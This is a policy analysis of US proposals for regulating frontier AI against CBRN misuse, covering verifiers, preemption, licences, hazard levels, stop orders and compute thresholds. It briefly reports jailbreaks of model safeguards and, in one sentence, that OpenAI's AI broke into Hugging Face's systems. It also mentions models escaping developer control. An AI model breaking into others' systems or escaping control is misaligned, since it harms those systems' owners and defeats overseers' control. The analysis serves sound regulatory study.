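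For AI, every very large developer could pay into a fund, and the Under Secretary could randomly assign each one an IVO for perhaps three years. A longer term would give the IVO time to learn the company's systems and would limit how many outsiders saw sensitive biology results. Random assignment would stop Birch from choosing a lenient verifier, but Birch could still get one by chance, so IVOs would still need common methods. Under the bill, developers hire their own IVOs, so Congress would probably have to change the text to allow this arrangement. The bill also provides for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to report every year on IVOs' independence and recommend changes.

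### Outsiders already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers are voluntarily trying something similar. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

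Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners work for the government and their findings can lead to binding orders, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Under the bill, the government would receive an IVO's full report at the same time as the developer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can redact what their assessors publish.

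The trial can still show whether outsiders with deep access find problems that ordinary testers miss, and whether they can protect secrets. METR is working inside both companies, so it could compare them using the same methods if both agreed. But Anthropic and OpenAI are among the more careful developers, and the trial can't show what happens when a company looks for the most lenient verifier.

### The dispute over preemption

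The most contested part of the bill is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It grew out of a broader proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which is what Sexton asked for.

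Under the preemption clause quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law specifically regulating model development. They could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking as examples of what the clause would displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the clause could also displace all three state laws on frontier developers. That is the more natural reading, since "continue in effect" plainly includes existing laws.

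The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal proposal on frontier AI so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The July bill's clause covers a narrower range of subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers handle that risk, and reporting of safety and security incidents. The bill does not define "new". If it means created after the federal law, then SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law remain in force. If it means going beyond federal law, the bill could override parts of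 all three. The clause covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which slightly favours the second reading.

Under that reading, Alder might have no enforceable duty to follow its framework for the first year after the bill became law. The clause has no delayed start, so it would apply immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

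The clause might still let states require safeguards, a power their present laws barely use, because the three areas it blocks do not include safeguards themselves. California could not make Birch report on its filter, hire a verifier or get outside approval before release, but it could arguably require Birch to have a filter. A court might disagree if it thought such a rule interfered with the federal scheme. The clause would clearly block the independent oversight that California legislators proposed in December 2026.

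State attorneys general would keep some role in enforcement. Those who opted in would receive incident and IVO reports and could sue developers under the federal law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would take priority.

Supporters want one rule for the whole country. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty states' laws. For companies of Alder's and Birch's size, the bill would be stricter than any of the three state laws, because none of those requires anyone to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Replacing state laws with the bill looks worse in the case of a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, because California requires it to publish and follow a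 framework and the federal bill would not.

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, and in September it backed the bill's requirement for independent evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025 but accepted that a federal transparency standard could later replace state rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September but said it would prefer federal legislation. Both companies support a national rule and differ mainly over whether states should wait for it.

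Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had warned against using SB 53 as a federal standard, thinks the July bill is better than the June draft. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects to the preemption clause and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is largely right. Any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but an engineer would have no such way to report that Alder had quietly abandoned its framework, and the bill has no protection against retaliation. Since whistleblowers may be the best source of information about weak CBRN safeguards, this would be a serious omission in a national law.

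### Where the bill stands

The House has not voted on the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees the day it was introduced. In August, after OpenAI's AI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

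On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, three other House members published an outline of separate legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse and must be reintroduced.

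## Licences, fixed safeguard levels and orders to stop

Under the FRONTIER Act, Birch could keep selling its model even if it refused to build a biology filter that its verifier said it needed. Three stronger instruments would remove that choice. A licence is government permission that a developer must get before it trains or releases a covered model. Under fixed safeguard levels, the government sorts models by danger and prescribes safeguards for each level, but a developer that has those safeguards can release its model without permission. A stop power lets the government suspend or restrict a model already in use.

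The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if officials do nothing.

| Instrument | What Birch must do before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Convince the government that its safeguards are good enough | Birch cannot sell its model |
| Fixed safeguard level | Install the safeguards for its model's level | Birch can sell its model, but breaks the law if it has no filter |
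| Stop power | Nothing | Birch keeps selling its model with no filter |

Governments can combine licences, fixed safeguard levels and orders to stop. An American nuclear power plant must have a licence, meet detailed technical rules, and shut down if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders it to.

### Licensing proposals in Congress

Licensing had influential supporters early on. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That September, the subcommittee's two senior members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short framework that would have required companies to register sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, companies would have needed programmes for managing risk,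 testing models before release and reporting incidents. But the framework covered many kinds of AI harm and did not specify what a CBRN test had to show, so Alder and Birch might both have qualified.

In 2024, four senators proposed a framework for federal oversight of AI hardware, development and release to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Jack Reed's office, presents it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from future models. On 19 December 2024, the senators turned it into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* describes the bill's central idea as a new AI Safety Review Office that would test frontier models before deployment. The bill would also have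 prohibited developers from deploying risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

*New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create Federal AI Safety Office* describes a procedure in which a developer would first assess its own system in a "take-home test", and the government would then have 90 days to examine the safeguards. Violations could bring fines of $1 million a day or up to ten years in prison. The bill would have given Birch a strong reason to build a filter, but the 90-day review is about half as long as the six-month lead that US developers seem to have over Chinese ones. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

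Some early supporters have since proposed weaker rules. Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would punish a developer for skipping the government's test but not for doing badly on it. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). OpenAI's current plan would not let CAISI block a release.

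A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the closest proposal to a licence now before Congress. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so it is much broader than a CBRN licence. Some employees of leading AI companies support it, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

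The newest proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026. Its author, Hamza Chaudhry, says it would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. He names chemical and biological weapons among the dangers. On his description, a company must have a system tested before releasing it, but he doesn't make clear whether the system must also pass, unless it is dangerous enough to be banned. If the ban covered only models that could design new pathogens, Birch could have a model tested, see it do badly and still release it, even if it helped novices make known pathogens.

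That would be weaker than what the Future of Life Institute has asked for before. In earlier recommendations to legislators, it called for licences for the most advanced models. Developers would have had to prove that a model was suitable for release, and independent auditors could have prohibited a release.

### Safeguards fixed by hazard level

A licensing agency can decide case by case which safeguards are good enough, so it could ask more of Alder than of Birch. Fixed levels set the requirement in advance. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, but they did not propose particular standards in the letter.

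*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, goes further. It proposes a common scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set the levels and the safeguards each requires. They would have six months to publish both.

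The idea of fixed safeguard levels comes from two older US systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold. An accident could do significant harm beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, but only nearby at a Category 3 facility. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for often fatal ones such as Ebola virus. Researchers at Level 4 wear air-supplied suits or handle the microbes in sealed cabinets.

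Suppose the AI scale also has four levels, and Level 3 covers any model that could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon. Alder's and Birch's models are both at Level 3, so they need the same safeguards.

| Level 3 requirement | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 of 1,000 dangerous test requests get through | Already complies | Must build a filter |
| Staff review flagged accounts within 24 hours | Already complies | Must hire reviewers |
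| The developer tests its filter every month | Already complies | Must start testing |

Birch can no longer save money by promising less. Alder also loses a disadvantage it has under SB 53, where Alder would break the law if its filter failed for three days but Birch would not. At Level 3, either company would break the law if its filter failed for that long.

This works only if regulators put equally capable models at the same level. Suppose Level 3 starts at a score of 60% on a set of 350 biology questions, and two companies each have a model whose true ability is exactly 60%. Chance alone could move either score about five points up or down. Each model is about as likely to score above the line as below it, so about half the time the two companies would be put at different levels and need different safeguards. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping a model at the lower level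 only if it scored below 55%. Each company would then have only about a 3% chance of avoiding Level 3 by luck, but some models slightly below the line would need safeguards meant for more dangerous ones.

Radioactive material is much easier to measure than a model's ability to help an attacker. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes thresholds based on capability, estimated risk and computing power. Computing power is the easiest to count, but developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less of it. Estimates of risk depend on numbers that nobody can measure well. To use capability instead, regulators need tests that different people would run and interpret in the same way. Tech Policy Press's *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* raises this as a problem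 for Anthropic's company policy. It would be a bigger problem for a national scale of safeguard levels, because a developer could sue over the level it was assigned.

The November paper proposes enforcing the scale by stationing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Government examiners would have an advantage over the FRONTIER Act's verifiers because Birch could neither choose nor pay them.

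The paper is vaguer about what would happen if an examiner found that Birch had no filter. Its passage on penalties covers AI for military and intelligence work, and companies that hide risks or recklessly ignore warnings. A company that sold an ordinary chatbot and admitted having no filter might not fit either description. Unless Congress made it an offence to release a model without the safeguards for its level, Birch could treat the scale as advice.

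### When the science moves

A hazard scale can go out of date if models become too capable for the biology questions to measure, or if attackers invent techniques that the 1,000 test requests don't include. A laboratory trial might also show that a Level 2 model that has been on sale for months gives novices real help after all.

Biosafety levels have adapted to change fairly well because they leave room for judgement. The CDC's manual tells laboratories to assess both the microbe and what they plan to do with it. Early in the Covid pandemic, the agency advised that laboratories could do routine diagnostic work on patients' samples at Level 2 but should grow the virus only at Level 3. It could give this advice within weeks because the manual is guidance, although the terms of research grants make it binding on many laboratories.

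The United States also keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. Officials must review the list at least every two years. An AI hazard scale reviewed only every two years could fall several generations of models behind, since developers release new ones every few months. The November paper sets a deadline for the first version of its scale but no timetable for revising it.

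Congress could write the levels into law in general terms, such as "meaningful help to a novice", and let an agency change the tests and safeguards at short notice. Quick changes would give the agency more power over individual companies, so the law could make urgent changes expire after a few months unless officials justified them in full. Birch would still have a complaint if the agency moved its model to a higher level after release, because it would have followed the law at launch and would now have to add a filter or withdraw the model. If Birch refused, the government would need the power to stop it.

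### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In Sexton's critical account, another company had found a jailbreak and told administration officials who had played no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so its motives are hard to guess.

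The directive effectively suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. Export controls normally restrict what American companies supply to foreigners, but they can also cover foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that can't tell which of its customers are foreign nationals may have to cut off everyone, which is probably why this export rule had such a wide effect. An order written for AI safety could have been much narrower, like the partial restrictions the FRONTIER Act would allow.

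According to Sexton, the directive did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions but didn't explain why, or what had changed to make the model safe. Other developers therefore learned nothing about what they needed to fix. Anthropic's customers couldn't tell whether the model had been dangerous in June, or whether it was safe when it came back.

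Sexton mainly objects to unequal treatment. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and asks whether officials would have suspended it after a similar phone call, or whether they were inclined to punish Anthropic because it had fallen out with the Pentagon. He bases the similarity on the models' coding skills, which are weak evidence of how well each resisted misuse. He also does not connect the jailbreak to biological weapons.

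Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that in June the administration also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. That weakens the claim that officials singled out Anthropic, but a request to postpone a launch harms a company much less than an order to withdraw a product its customers already use. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the United States already had an informal licensing system whose criteria companies could not find out.

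The trigger for an order is a bigger problem than the motive behind it. Determined testers can find some way around almost any model's safeguards, as outside testers did even with Anthropic's improved filters. If one jailbreak is enough to justify an order, officials can stop nearly any developer they choose. Careful companies are also the most exposed. A researcher who gets past Alder's filter has something to report to the government, but Birch has no filter, so there is no jailbreak of it to report.

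A fair rule for stop orders would apply the same test to every model at a given hazard level. Officials could stop any model that let through more than a stated share of dangerous requests. Fable 5 might have failed such a test, but officials would have had to give it to GPT-5.5 too.

### Proposals for a stop power in law

Several members of Congress want a stop power with clearer limits. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come with deadlines, hearings and court review. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow models. When he presented the bill, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited a hack involving OpenAI's models and the White House's actions against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

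*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* describes a bill that would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to suspend accounts or risky uses, cut off users and shut a model down completely. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. Regulators could match their response to the threat, for example by limiting a model's capabilities. That option would suit CBRN misuse, because most customers would barely notice if a model stopped answering questions about virology.

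Senate negotiators have discussed broader powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that federal courts would have a role. A duty of care could apply to Birch even if no regulation mentioned filters, but it would leave the same uncertainty as New York's original ban on unreasonable risk.

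### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to issue stop orders, but with much tighter limits than in the June directive. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published the same month, proposes requiring developers to test their models, publish the results and bring in an independent evaluator (Anthropic, 2026). These duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

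The framework sets out options for blocking unsafe models, which lawmakers could combine as they liked. In the fullest version, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published its required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

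The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases restrict models already on sale.

One optional limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If Birch's evaluator thought trained refusals were enough, the agency could not demand a filter, even if its own testers got all 1,000 dangerous requests through. The agency could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified, was badly informed or had a conflict of interest. Anthropic recognises that developers may look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random in high-stakes cases.

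The framework also addresses the complaint about Fable 5. An agency would have to apply its process consistently, "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", and a developer could challenge a decision in a fast court review. Under that rule, officials who stopped Fable 5 would have had to show that they would treat an equally capable OpenAI model the same way. However, the rule doesn't determine how strict the standard is, since an agency could treat Alder and Birch equally by letting both sell their models with no filter.

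The framework also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's SB 53 covers. Its four risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Leaving out nuclear weapons is defensible because a chatbot can't supply the fissile material they need, but chemical weapons need no ingredient that rare, so their omission is harder to justify.

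In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

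The draft's harm thresholds are close to those already in state law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked them, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently "isn't really a problem". The thresholds matter less for biology than that remark suggests, because a contagious pathogen could easily exceed them.

The word "imminent" is a more serious limit. In the June framework, a significant risk was enough for some remedies, and imminence mattered only for urgent temporary ones. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, but it looks weaker on this point. A judge might well decide that Birch's model posed no imminent risk if nobody was known to be planning an attack. By the time officials could prove that someone was planning one, an order would probably come too late.

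Anthropic would benefit from the requirement to go to a judge, since the June directive took its products off the market without a judge's approval. But the requirement would also protect every other developer from a similar order. It need not cause much delay, because federal judges can grant temporary orders within days when the danger is urgent.

### Delay and mistakes

Weaker rules avoid the dangers of licences and stop orders mainly by letting Birch sell its model without a filter. To compare this with the possible cost of delay, suppose again that Alder's and Birch's models each produce $5 billion in benefits a year, and that Birch's adds 0.2 successful attacks a year without a filter. Suppose also that each attack does $10 billion in harm, the lower estimate, and that Birch could build its filter while it developed the model.

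| Rule | Benefits lost while models are unavailable | Harm prevented in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with a 90-day review | $2.5 billion | About $2 billion |
| Licence with a 30-day review | $0.8 billion | About $2 billion |
| Fixed safeguard level that Birch obeys | None | About $2 billion |
| Stop order after six months, lifted a month later | $0.4 billion | About $1 billion |

The slow licence does slightly more harm than good here, but the fast one is clearly worthwhile. If an attack cost $100 billion, even the slow licence would prevent eight times as much harm as it caused. The estimate of lost benefits is probably too high, because people could use older models while they waited. A licence does noticeably better than a fixed level only if Birch might ignore the rule or lie about its filter. That is a good reason to save licences for the most dangerous models, where one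 lie could do the most damage.

Drug regulation shows the benefits and drawbacks of delay. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries but few in the United States. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes. Sexton gives the recent example of a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

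Officials also have a personal reason to be slow. If they approve a product that kills people, people will blame them, but if they approve a useful product two years late, few will notice the benefits lost in the meantime.

### Barriers to entry

A licence can cost so much that only large companies apply. The reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its application for a new reactor design, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified in 2023. An AI licence need not cost nearly as much, since testers can try a model's safeguards in days. Still, RAND warns that overly strict security requirements for AI developers could create barriers for small firms and reduce innovation.

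Pathogen rules offer a closer comparison because they also try to keep dangerous biological knowledge and materials from attackers. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues estimated that, after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, each published paper from American research on select agents took two to five times as much research money as before. The law made this work much less efficient without requiring scientists to stop it.

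An AI scale could spare most small developers by requiring nothing of models at the lowest levels. A start-up with a model at Level 3 would still need a filter, though the government could help pay for it.

### Regulator error and political misuse

A regulator can also fail to notice a danger. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax bacteria in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway had been shipping such samples for about a decade. It was registered to work with select agents, and federal inspectors had visited it without catching the error. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that the select agent programme was not fully independent of all the laboratories it inspected, some of which belonged to the agencies that ran the programme.

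Common rules can also spread a mistake. If a government test overlooks one kind of jailbreak, every developer may build a filter with the same weakness. Companies that choose their own safeguards are less likely to share a flaw, even if many of them do too little. Regulators can keep some variety in safeguards by treating each level as a minimum and letting developers meet it in different ways. They could also pay outsiders who find jailbreaks that the official test misses.

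Political misuse is harder to prevent, and a licence makes it easier to hide. Officials have to issue an order to stop a model already on sale, and the company can challenge that order, but they can hurt a company that needs a licence by leaving its application undecided. Automatic approval after a deadline would have the same weakness as OpenAI's plan for CAISI, since Birch could release its model whenever the agency was short of staff. Letting a company ask a judge to order a decision would avoid this but add further delay.

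An independent agency might resist political pressure better than a department whose head works for the president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, so Congress could not rely on fixed terms alone to protect an AI regulator. Published test results would add some protection, because officials who approved Birch when 1,000 requests got through but refused Alder when 10 did would have to defend that decision in court.

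## Models and developers that the rules do not reach

A regulator's power to stop Birch applies only if the law covers Birch's model. A model can fall outside the law because it took too little computing to train, because anyone can download it, or because its developer is in another country. These gaps matter to careful developers as well as to the public. In the three-firm example, a single uncovered competitor left the firms that obeyed slightly worse off than they would have been with no rule.

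### Computing thresholds

Most laws and bills on frontier AI apply to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The amount of computing is a crude guide to danger, but a developer knows it in advance, and using it doesn't require agreement on how to test whether a model is dangerous. CSIS notes that American bills often set a high threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the threshold |
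|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year, for most duties | The Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and spending tiers | The Under Secretary can raise it; only Congress could lower it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, and the Commission can designate models below it | The Commission |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency would review it at least yearly |

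The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act prints its number as "10✖26", which literally means 260. A court would surely read it as 10^26.

Even a threshold of 10^26 operations may be too high to cover many of today's best models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computation than that to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less". Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. SB 53 counts that stage too, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so those models fall below the threshold under the law's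 definition.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that several of its Opus models used less. If he is right, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, but the framework it must publish and follow has to cover only the models above that threshold. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections for an Opus model, but the law might not require it to keep such protections on later Opus models.

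The threshold will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. If Birch waited until then to train an equally capable model from scratch, the model would be far below California's threshold and also below the EU's.

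That rate is uncertain. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower one, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, Birch's model would still take 3.5 × 10^25 operations to train after two years, and would stay above the EU's threshold for more than four. Davidson (2026) also points out, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer trying to match an old frontier model with a much smaller run might therefore save less than the sixfold rate implies. But at either rate, a model that only just qualifies under SB 53 today would not qualify if its developer trained it again next year.

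Our World in Data reports that the computing used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26. A fixed threshold will therefore keep catching the largest new models, but it will miss models that use less computing and still match the frontier models of a year or two earlier. That gap is not acceptable for CBRN misuse, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is no safer once a better model exists.

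The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to fix. Its Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and set it where it best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking better algorithms into account. But the bill only lets the Under Secretary raise it. If falling training costs showed that the right threshold was 10^25, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold to match. The drafters presumably wanted to protect small companies from a regulator that kept widening its reach. LawAI has argued that thresholds can turn out to be too high or too low, which is a good reason to let a regulator lower them as well as raise them.

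California's system is slower but more balanced, because the Department of Technology, in its yearly advice to the Legislature, could recommend a lower threshold as easily as a higher one. Outsiders will find it hard to check either recommendation, because about half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no computing figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

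### Thresholds based on capability

The rules could instead cover models based on what they can do. Anthropic keeps a computing threshold for now in its June framework, but accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a capability threshold may then make sense. However, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a small developer may not know how.

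One shortcut is to measure a model's general ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their work using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Loss falls as models improve, whatever computing they used, so it does not become outdated as the 10^26 compute threshold does. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, among other things. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. Loss was also meant for pacing the most advanced AI research, and it is a poor substitute for a biology test.

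Another approach is to regulate the company, so that the duty covers all its models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The largest developers would be easy to identify by their spending on AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Regulating companies by their spending would stop a big company from selling an unprotected model just because the model was cheap to train, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

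A two-step rule would probably work better than any single threshold. Every developer whose model took more than, say, 10^24 operations to train would have to let a regulator test it on a short set of biology questions. Only models that scored above a set level would need safeguards, and most developers would have no duties beyond the test. If 200 models a year exceeded that amount of computation and each test cost $20,000, the programme would cost $4 million a year, not much more than one company's filter in the earlier example.

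California may go further. A state report, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the standards literally covered every company, there would be no threshold problem. But a company whose model only transcribes meetings doesn't need a full set of CBRN safeguards, so the Legislature would still need a way to decide which standards apply to which models.

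### Specialised biological models

Coverage depends on how general a model is as well as how much computing was used to train it. The FRONTIER Act covers foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. SB 53 uses a similar definition, and the EU's duties apply to general-purpose models. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences would probably meet none of these definitions, however much computing its training used.

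Biological AI models are useful for designing drugs, enzymes and vaccines. They aren't chatbots, so they are of little use to a novice, but they could help a skilled team design a new weapon. That risk is closer to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold than to CB-1. One of the largest of these models is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025 with its weights. Its published size and training data imply that training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold in SB 53.

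President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the biological threshold about twentyfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws did not replace the biological threshold.

Few developers of biological models have added safeguards voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any. Many of those tools probably need none, since they do tasks such as predicting how a known protein folds. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later found that further training could restore some of the ability the model lacked as a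 result.

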